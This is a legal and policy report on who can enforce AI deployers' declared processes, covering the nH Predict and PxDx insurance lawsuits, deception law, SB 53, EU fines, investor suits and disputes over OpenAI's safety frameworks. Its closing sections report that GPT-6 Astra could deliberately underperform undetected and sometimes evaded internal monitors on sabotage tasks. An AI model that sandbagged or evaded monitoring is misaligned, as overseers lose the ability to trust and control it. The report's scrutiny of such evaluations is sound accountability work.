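| Decisions | Names of clinicians involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | Names of the thousands involved across the whole class |

Giving the plaintiffs the discipline records but not the source code is reasonable. The code would show how nH Predict reaches an estimate, but not whether a physician felt free to ignore it. An email telling coordinators to keep to the projected date would be much better evidence of who was deciding. The order does not specify how to choose the 300 patients. They would need to be chosen at random, rather than picked by either side, to support conclusions about the whole class.

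UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019 and objected to producing anything from before then, arguing that earlier records could not show what the software did. The judge ordered it to produce policies and training materials from January 2017 onwards. She reasoned that if UnitedHealth changed its training, incentives or denials when the software arrived, the change could be circumstantial evidence that it broke the contract. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls the earlier records a "baseline" in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

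She cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software may not have caused the increase, because naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month that the software arrived, and its physicians may have been stricter than their predecessors. Changes in how UnitedHealth treated its staff would be better evidence. If nobody was disciplined for approving long stays in 2018, but coordinators were disciplined in 2020 whenever a stay ran past the software's projection, stricter physicians alone could not easily explain the difference.

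The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days to hand over the records. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company asked for more time because there was so much data and some of the records were nearly nine years old. The judge gave it another month, and in May she granted a further short extension in her *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). By then the lawsuit was about two and a half years old.

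### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is a dispute over whether a doctor's signature on a denial counts as a doctor's decision. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the code for a test or treatment matched a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. When the codes did not match, the system could send the claim to a company doctor to deny. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, signing them in batches and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

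The total time is easy to work out:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor working 40 hours a week could have signed every denial in two and a half weeks. To spend ten minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed 50,000 hours of physician time, or nearly 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

Doctors may have reviewed a few cases carefully despite the low average, but the total time limits how many. In 100 hours, they could complete 600 reviews of ten minutes each, which is 0.2% of the denials, and they would have no time left to sign the rest. Even at one minute each, they could complete only 6,000, or 2%. An outsider who knows the number of denials and the total time can therefore show, without opening any patient's file, that most reviews were very short.

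Cigna says critics have misdescribed PxDx, which it describes as a simple way to match codes without AI. It says it applies PxDx to common, low-cost services after patients have received them, so the process doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and it helps doctors get paid faster. If this is right, 1.2 seconds may be long enough to confirm a mismatch between two codes, because a doctor can see that a form is missing an accepted diagnosis without reading the patient's history.

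That answer is convincing only if the plan allowed Cigna to deny a claim because of its codes. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the lawsuit but let some claims continue. The plans assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had departed from those terms by relying on PxDx. A doctor could correctly check whether a treatment's code appears on a list without deciding whether the treatment was necessary for that patient.

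The plaintiffs in the Cigna case may have less to uncover than those suing UnitedHealth. A doctor signed the denials, and there is a published figure for how long it took. If Cigna cannot show that the figure is misleading, the case may depend mostly on what the plan required of the doctor. In *Lokken*, the parties still dispute both what the promise meant and what the physicians did.

### The same software at Humana

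Humana also used nH Predict, and its members sued over similar facts in a Kentucky case, *Barrows v. Humana*. They say that Humana promised an individual assessment by medical professionals but disciplined employees who departed from the program's estimates. One member, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal.

The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (August 2025) granted only part of Humana's request to dismiss the case. Judge Tunheim had treated every claim before him as a challenge to a denial of benefits, but the Kentucky judge thought that most of the Humana claims, including those for breach of contract and good faith, were about paying for one kind of review and receiving another. Members could prove that without showing that any denial was wrong, so they did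 not have to go through Medicare's appeals first.

On this view, breaking a promise about process can harm people who were never refused anything. The contract and good faith claims against Humana cover everyone who bought a plan, including members who never asked for care. The remaining contract claims against UnitedHealth cover only members who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

Humana argued that its Evidence of Coverage, which sets out what a plan covers, was not a contract. The judge rejected this because the document calls itself "part of our contract with you". Humana also pointed out that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, can already act against plans that mislead their members. The judge answered that, if the allegations were true, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no patient could finish the appeals process.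 Her answer is not entirely convincing, because CMS could investigate a misleading document without waiting for a patient's appeal.

### What is a broken process worth?

A patient who proves that no physician made the decision must still show what she lost. The full value of the care she went without or paid for herself may overstate her loss, because a physician who had read the file might also have refused it. If a proper review had a 30% chance of approving $20,000 of care, a court could value the lost review at $6,000, much as the trial judge in the Johnson & Johnson case valued each missed target by its chance of success.

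To estimate that chance, though, the court would have to consider whether Medicare covered the care. The judge in the Western District of Kentucky warned that members who want damages for a wrong benefits decision must go through the appeals process, although she excused the Humana plaintiffs from finishing it. In *Lokken*, considering coverage would bring the court back to the federal standards that defeated the other claims.

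The *Lokken* plaintiffs therefore also propose to measure what they overpaid. They argue that members bought a plan in which clinicians would decide and received a less valuable one in which software did. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) calls the difference in value a "price premium". This measure doesn't depend on whether any patient deserved more care, but it requires a price for the promised process, which is unusually hard to find in Medicare Advantage.

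UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) explains how the pricing works. Each year a plan sends CMS a bid, its expected monthly cost per member, and CMS compares the bid with a benchmark for the area. If the bid is higher, the plan collects the excess from members' premiums or other sources. If the bid is lower, the plan returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits for members.

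Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and a bid includes $5 for physician reviews that never happen. If the bid is $1,040 and members pay all of the excess, each member pays $40 a month instead of the $35 she should have paid, and loses $60 a year. If the bid is $940, she pays no premium with or without the $5. Had the bid left out the $5, that money would have gone partly to the government and partly into her extra benefits. UnitedHealth says that many of its members pay no premium, so those members probably could not have overpaid one.

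UnitedHealth has a further objection, the filed-rate doctrine. When a regulator has approved a price, this rule bars a court from awarding damages based on a lower price that the regulator might have approved if the company had behaved properly. The rule applies even if the company misled the regulator. The $60 in the example would be damages of this kind, because a court would have to suppose that CMS would have approved a bid of $1,035.

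In response, the plaintiffs cite an earlier case from the same court, which held that the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had never disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator. Whether the doctrine protects UnitedHealth may therefore depend largely on what it told CMS about its reviews. If so, a company that conceals a change in its process from both its regulator and its customers would have a weaker defence than one that disclosed it.

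The two sides also disagree about when this theory first appeared. The plaintiffs say they described overpayment in their original complaint in 2023 and used the term "price premium" in July 2024. UnitedHealth says it learned only in April 2026 that they meant to rely on inaccurate bids to CMS. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Judge Elkins let the company add the filed-rate defence on 1 September 2026. She did not rule on whether the defence was correct.

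The overpayment theory fits the Humana case better than the UnitedHealth case. If members paid too much for a process they did not get, every member lost money, even those who were never ill. But the remaining members of the UnitedHealth class lost benefits, and an overpayment of a few dollars a month would be a poor measure of the Lokken family's loss.

### Still far from a trial

When UnitedHealth filed its request in August 2026, neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required the plaintiffs to ask for approval of their class by the end of December 2026 and gave December 2027 as the expected date for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may slip, because in September Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to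 propose new deadlines for the remaining steps. Humana and Cigna were also still fighting their cases at the end of September, according to Potter.

The court's decision on whether to approve the class could matter nearly as much as the trial. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth argues that the patients' circumstances differ too much for a single case. That objection would be strong if the court had to decide whether each patient needed more care, but it is weaker if the main question is whether UnitedHealth routinely left decisions to nH Predict, because the same policies, targets and training records would bear on every patient's claim. If the court refuses to approve the class, each patient would have to sue alone, and few could afford to over a price premium of $60 a year.

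## Who can penalise a deployer that breaks its declared process?

A deployer that breaks its declared process can be penalised mainly by its customers, public officials and, if it has sold shares to the public, its investors. A customer who cannot afford to sue, such as a patient in dispute with her insurer, depends on the others to act. Several of the laws that officials and investors use punish false statements about the process, not the failure to follow it, so a deployer that describes its practices vaguely is less likely to be penalised.

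| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A customer, and occasionally someone the contract was meant to benefit | A promise in the contract, a breach and usually a loss | Damages |
| Deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | A statement likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | A court or agency order, sometimes a penalty |
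| Laws on safety frameworks | Usually one public authority | That the company did not follow its own framework, or misdescribed it | A fine |
| Undertakings to officials | The official who received the undertaking | A breach of its terms | A court order |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A false statement that mattered to investors | Damages or a fine |

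### Customers and the people behind them

A hospital that buys diagnostic software can sue if the supplier skips a test that the contract requires. But suppliers' standard terms often limit damages to the fees the customer paid. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year and the untested software leads to $5 million in patient claims, a limit of one year's fees would let it recover at most 4% of its loss. The hospital could also cancel the contract, which may worry the supplier more.

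The patients did not sign that contract, and American courts let an outsider enforce other people's contract only if the parties meant to benefit her. It isn't enough that she would gain from it. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee sued her employer's payroll company, which she blamed for underpaying her. California's highest court asked whether she would benefit from the payroll contract, whether a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and whether letting her sue would fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. She lost because employers hire a payroll company to make their own work easier, even though employees depend on it to get their wages right.

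A software supplier could give a patient much the same answer, since hospitals buy diagnostic software partly to save their own staff time. The patient would have a better case if the contract stated that the tests were meant to protect patients and that patients could enforce them. Few suppliers would agree to this, and many commercial contracts include a clause that denies rights to anyone but the parties.

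Outsiders have no more success enforcing promises made to a government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that limited the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran some of these clinics sued the companies for overcharging. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because Congress had left enforcement to the government, and the agreements only repeated what the law already required. If a developer promised the White House it would test a model, someone harmed by that model would have at least as much trouble enforcing the promise, because she would first have to show that it was a contract.

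### False statements about one's own practices

Deception law does not require a contract. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. In 2011, for example, it accused Facebook of falsely claiming to have checked the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" scheme. Developers had paid for the badge, but according to the FTC, Facebook had checked their apps no more than anyone else's.

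The tense of a commitment can affect whether breaking it counts as deception. "A physician reviews every denial" is a claim about present practice, so it becomes false as soon as physicians stop doing so. If the company instead writes "A physician will review every denial", it is making a promise, which is not a lie if the company meant to keep it. A regulator could still argue that the company repeats the promise for as long as the statement stays on its website.

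The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled the 2011 case, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the resulting order. The FTC could seldom pursue an insurer over its reviews, because federal law leaves most insurance business to the states. It also has little power over nonprofit organisations, including many American hospitals.

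States have their own deception laws, which often provide for fines from the start. Florida is using one against OpenAI.

### Which statements Florida is relying on

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges five kinds of deception. Four are that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, exaggerated its ability to do complex tasks, gave it misleadingly human traits and failed to warn of its dangers. The fifth, and the only one that concerns a process, is that OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing".

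Most of the statements Florida quotes describe the product. They include posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, advertisements in which it helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court might think too general to mislead anyone.

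The allegations about testing are more specific. Florida says that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a competing release from Google, spent one week on safety tests that should have taken months, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida still has to connect the short testing to something OpenAI led consumers to believe, because a short test does not by itself make any statement false. If OpenAI had advertised two months of testing, this would be easy. If it claimed only to test its models, a week of testing may make the claim true, and the court would have to decide how much testing a reasonable consumer would expect.

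The complaint also describes OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a new team working on keeping very advanced AI under control. According to Florida, the team received 1% to 2%. A numerical pledge like this is much easier to check than whether testing was "adequate", but Florida does not list it among the five deceptions, perhaps because few people would choose a chatbot on that basis.

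Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The court might treat one misleading advertisement as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000, or count each of a million users who saw it, which would raise the maximum to $10 billion.

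The case is still at an early stage. A federal judge returned it to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction in the same case, according to Rohrer (2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026, *Stop calling it safe*). If the court granted it, someone would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and a federal appeals court has cancelled an FTC order for lacking such detail.

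### The order that nobody could enforce

In about 2005, somebody at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. The FTC decided that LabMD's security had been unreasonable. It ordered the company to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate" to its size and activities, and to maintain it for at least 20 years.

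The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD in June 2018. Judge Tjoflat, who wrote the opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had treated consumers unfairly, then imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order.

Suppose the FTC complained that LabMD's programme lacked some safeguard, *x*. An expert for the FTC would testify that any reasonable programme includes *x*, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would disagree. The order did not mention *x*, so the judge would have no basis for choosing between them. The FTC would fail because it must prove contempt of court by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than usual. If the judge told LabMD to add *x* anyway, he would be rewriting the order. The FTC could then return for *y*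 and later *z*, until the court was in effect running the company.

This is hard to reconcile with Scott and Triantis's defence of vague contract terms, in which a court hears from both sides and picks a suitable proxy afterwards. The two cases differ partly in the standard of proof and partly in the sanction. A court in a contract case usually compensates someone for a loss. LabMD could have faced a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation of an FTC order, or for each day of a continuing one, and the judge thought it unfair to punish a company that could not tell what the order required. A promise of "meaningful review" may therefore be clear enough for a customer to win damages but too vague for a regulator to obtain a fine.

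Tjoflat also described an order that would have worked. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. An inspector could check compliance by trying to install one.

The FTC changed its orders in response. In *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), the agency explained that companies would still have to run a comprehensive security programme and also adopt specific safeguards against the problems in the complaint, such as yearly staff training, encryption and systems for detecting security incidents. Alston & Bird's *Cyber Alert January 17, 2020* (2020) counts seven orders that reflect the new approach.

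Under the new orders, the FTC can also approve the outside assessors who review a company's programme, and must reapprove them every two years, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020). Assessors must give the agency the documents behind their conclusions. Executives must also provide certifications, according to LexBlog, so data security now involves them as well as technical staff.

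The more specific terms solve only part of the problem. A company that skips its yearly training has plainly broken the order, but one that holds the training and ignores an unlisted danger can still argue that its general duty is as vague as LabMD's was. An order against an insurer would have the same weakness if it required only "meaningful human oversight". The regulator could enforce the order more easily if it also barred any denial from taking effect until a physician had opened the hospital's records.

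### When the law makes a company follow its own rules

California's SB 53 lets the company write the specific terms. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law does not cover an insurer that merely licenses a chatbot.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The law doesn't set the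 thresholds or require any particular test.

When it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. An outsider can compare this summary with the framework and look for missing steps. The company may redact details to protect, for example, trade secrets or security, but it must generally explain why and keep the full text for five years.

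A company can break the law by failing to follow its framework, even if nobody was hurt. It can also break the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. That exception covers only statements. Suppose a framework requires two rounds of testing, and the company misses one but reasonably believes it did both. Announcing that it followed the framework would not break the law, but missing the round would.

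Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Outside critics have already alleged breaches, but they cannot sue under these provisions, even if the attorney general does nothing. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a misleading safety statement could still lead to a claim under laws against deception.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company covered by the main duties. Suppose a promised test would delay a release by a month and cost $50 million in lost sales. Leaving aside any damage to its reputation, a company that skipped the test and paid the maximum for one violation would be $49 million better off. Even at the maximum penalty, skipping the test would cost more than following the framework only if a court found more than 50 violations.

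A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop a test, release a model and reveal the change weeks later. The omission might show up sooner in the company's summary for the new model, which it must publish no later than the release.

It is unclear how far *LabMD* would protect a company with a vague framework. The company could argue that it had no fair warning of what its promise of "appropriate testing" required. But a court may be less sympathetic to that argument because an AI company chooses its own words, whereas the FTC wrote the order against LabMD.

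### Larger fines in Europe

SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Under New York's version, as the governor announced it in December 2025, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Those amounts would do little to deter a company facing a delay that would cost it $50 million.

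The European Union can impose much larger fines, but they are tied less directly to a company's own framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, they agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give the Commission's AI Office access to it. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

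To fine a company, the Commission would have to show that it infringed the Act, for example by failing to assess and reduce a serious risk, and not just that it broke the Code. The fine could be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. A one-in-ten chance of that fine has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the delay would cost. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily it will do so.

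### Promises to attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both attorneys general oversee charitable assets and could have challenged the plan in court. Delaware issued a statement that it did not object, California signed a memorandum of understanding, and both set conditions.

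Under these terms, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model.

The undertakings are process commitments about who decides and what they may consider. An attorney general could easily prove that OpenAI had abolished the committee. It would be much harder to prove that a director had considered revenue when approving a release, unless she had written it down, as Johnson & Johnson's chief financial officer did. The committee also may stop releases but does not have to, so OpenAI might not have broken the undertakings if the committee approved a model after a week of testing.

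An attorney general who found a breach could ask a court to make OpenAI comply. In serious cases, attorneys general can also use their general powers over charities to seek the removal of a nonprofit's directors, which may be a stronger threat than a $1 million fine. But ChatGPT's users are not parties to the undertakings, and *Astra* suggests that courts would be reluctant to let them sue over promises made to a government. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so a new official could take a different view of what OpenAI promised.

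### What investors can claim

A company that sells shares to the public can also be liable to its investors for what it says about its safety process. Anthropic has been in this position since its shares began trading in November 2026.

Before a company sells new shares, it must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Investors who bought those shares can recover losses caused by an important false statement in that document, even if the mistake was innocent. For other public statements, such as a blog post about safety testing, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. They must also show that the deception caused their losses and that they relied on the statement, although courts often presume reliance when the shares trade in an efficient market.

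Shareholders' claims can be far larger than the fines under SB 53. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its shares fall by 2% when the public learns that it skipped tests it claimed to run. Its shareholders lose $10 billion. If a tenth of the shares belong to people who bought while the false statement was inflating the price, their claims could come to about $1 billion. None of that money would go to anyone the untested model harmed, and the company's other shareholders would bear much of the cost.

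The SEC can bring its own cases. In March 2024 it fined Delphia, an investment adviser, $225,000 for falsely claiming that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. As in the case over Facebook's "Verified Apps", the regulator compared a specific claim about a practice with what the company did.

Companies often argue that a statement was puffery, a defence that worked for the insurer Cigna. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules on Medicare and similar programmes. In 2016 federal regulators found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new Medicare Advantage members, and its share price fell. A federal appeals court dismissed the investors' lawsuit in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) because it thought the statements were too generic to assure anyone that Cigna was following the rules.

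After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, investors alleged that BP had exaggerated how many of its operations a new safety system covered. They said the system did not apply to rigs that BP hired from other companies, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas allowed a claim about BP's specific statement of the system's scope to proceed. By the same reasoning, investors would probably have no claim against Anthropic for saying that it takes safety seriously, but they might have one if it said that an outside team tests every model when it had released one without that test.

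The BP investors still had to show what the statement had cost them. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class over the fall in price that followed. Some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, and the court saw no way to separate those investors from the rest. Pension funds and other large investors could afford to sue BP individually, and many did.

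## Have AI companies followed the safety procedures they published?

AI companies have probably departed from some of their published safety procedures, but outsiders can rarely prove it because almost all the evidence comes from documents the companies wrote. In the main disputes, the company and its critics agree on most of the publicly known facts but disagree about what the procedure required.

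### What sixteen companies disclosed

The broadest study covers the pledges that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff access its model weights. They looked only for evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two researchers scored every question separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

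The average score was 53%, or 54% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four. Companies did worst on their pledge to protect unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper puts that average at 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

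These scores measure only what the companies disclosed. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company that left them unprotected. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief.

The method could also overstate companies' compliance. Fourteen of them got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

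The two researchers used the same documents and questions to score whether companies had shown that they kept their pledges. They initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, nearly a quarter, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the wording of the pledges.

### Promises that are hard to break

Companies' own safety frameworks are longer than the White House pledges but often not much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the research group SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 51%.

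The evaluation covers what companies wrote, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its framework. A company that promises little can easily keep its promises. But the evaluation helps explain why breaches are so hard to establish. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

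Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A company may have good reason to drop a test that turned out to measure nothing useful. But unless it publishes a list of changes with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it dropped a test for that reason or because the test was inconvenient.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

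On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if, for example, it can automate complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three tests the company uses as warning signs.

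For cybersecurity risks, the framework's table of safeguards requires protections against misalignment that meet OpenAI's High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its users or sabotaging research. If OpenAI's staff use such a model widely, it could do damage before any customer uses it.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, and said it would make the autonomy condition more explicit.

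OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. In the risk column of the same row, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Under the framework, staff also choose safeguards based on how a harm could plausibly happen. If only an autonomous model could cause this harm, OpenAI could argue that other models need no safeguards against it.

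The text gives more support to the Midas Project. The disputed entry contains a condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the entry above it requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment". OpenAI could have put an autonomy condition in the same place. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that the requirement still applies to a model that lacks autonomy, and that OpenAI could meet it by providing evidence of that lack.

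A separate table on long-range autonomy lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" if a model has High capabilities in any of the main risk areas. OpenAI could therefore say that the report is due only when a model has both autonomy and a High capability. But the cybersecurity entry would then add little, because the autonomy table would already cover that case.

Outside readers mostly understood the clause as the Midas Project did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary written before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards, qualified by "probably", among the things that High cyber capability would trigger. After the release, two commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the language was unambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that Nathan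 Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, reached the same conclusion.

### How did OpenAI know the model lacked autonomy?

Even if OpenAI is right about the clause, it still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests had not shown this ability and that its experts agreed, including its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

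The card also includes some contrary evidence from a US government testing centre, which found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. That does not prove the model has long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, but it makes the ability harder to rule out.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust way to rule that out either. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, widespread internal use would have required the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

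OpenAI probably did not already have adequate safeguards in place. It monitored how the model behaved when staff used it, but only after the fact. It wrote in the card that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it sets out whether its protections are sufficient. OpenAI did think the monitoring showed that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

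Outsiders could raise the complaint just by comparing the clause with the system card, but they could not see the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning or check how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model. If OpenAI had not volunteered its note about the ambiguous wording and its comments on monitoring, its critics would have had much less evidence, so companies may learn from this episode to disclose less.

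### Three releases without a risk tier

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For three of these, OpenAI describes a scale from Tier 1 to Tier 3.

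In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not given a tier to any major model released since then, namely the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September). The system cards for these models do not mention tiers and have no sections that match the four risks, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, but the card's list of changes does not mention tiers either.

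Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on several passages of uneven strength.

| Subject | OpenAI's wording | Effect on the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a risk | It uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI can argue that a tier was not practicable |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | OpenAI seems to need a tier before it can make this decision |
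| Harmful manipulation | Its approach "remains exploratory", with no tiers listed | There was no tier to assign |
| Loss of control | It describes three tiers but calls most of this scale "exploratory" | OpenAI could have assigned a tier, though it may change the scale |
| Publication | It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports | OpenAI did not expressly promise to publish the tier |

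Forlini describes a firmer commitment than the framework contains, in which OpenAI assigns a tier to each of the four risks and takes particular precautions at each tier. The framework does not link particular precautions to the tiers.

The Midas Project can easily show that OpenAI did not publish tiers in the system cards, but the framework does not clearly require OpenAI to publish them. The framework comes closer to requiring OpenAI to assign tiers internally, but outsiders cannot see whether it did.

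The missing tier matters least for cyberattacks, because readers can infer it. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its older Preparedness Framework, and its definition of Critical is almost identical to its description of Tier 3.

Loss of control has no such equivalent, and the complaint is stronger here because SB 53 requires a published summary of the risk assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does contain relevant evidence. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. Getting past monitors sometimes may not count as doing so reliably, but a reader can't tell which tier OpenAI would choose, or whether it chose one.

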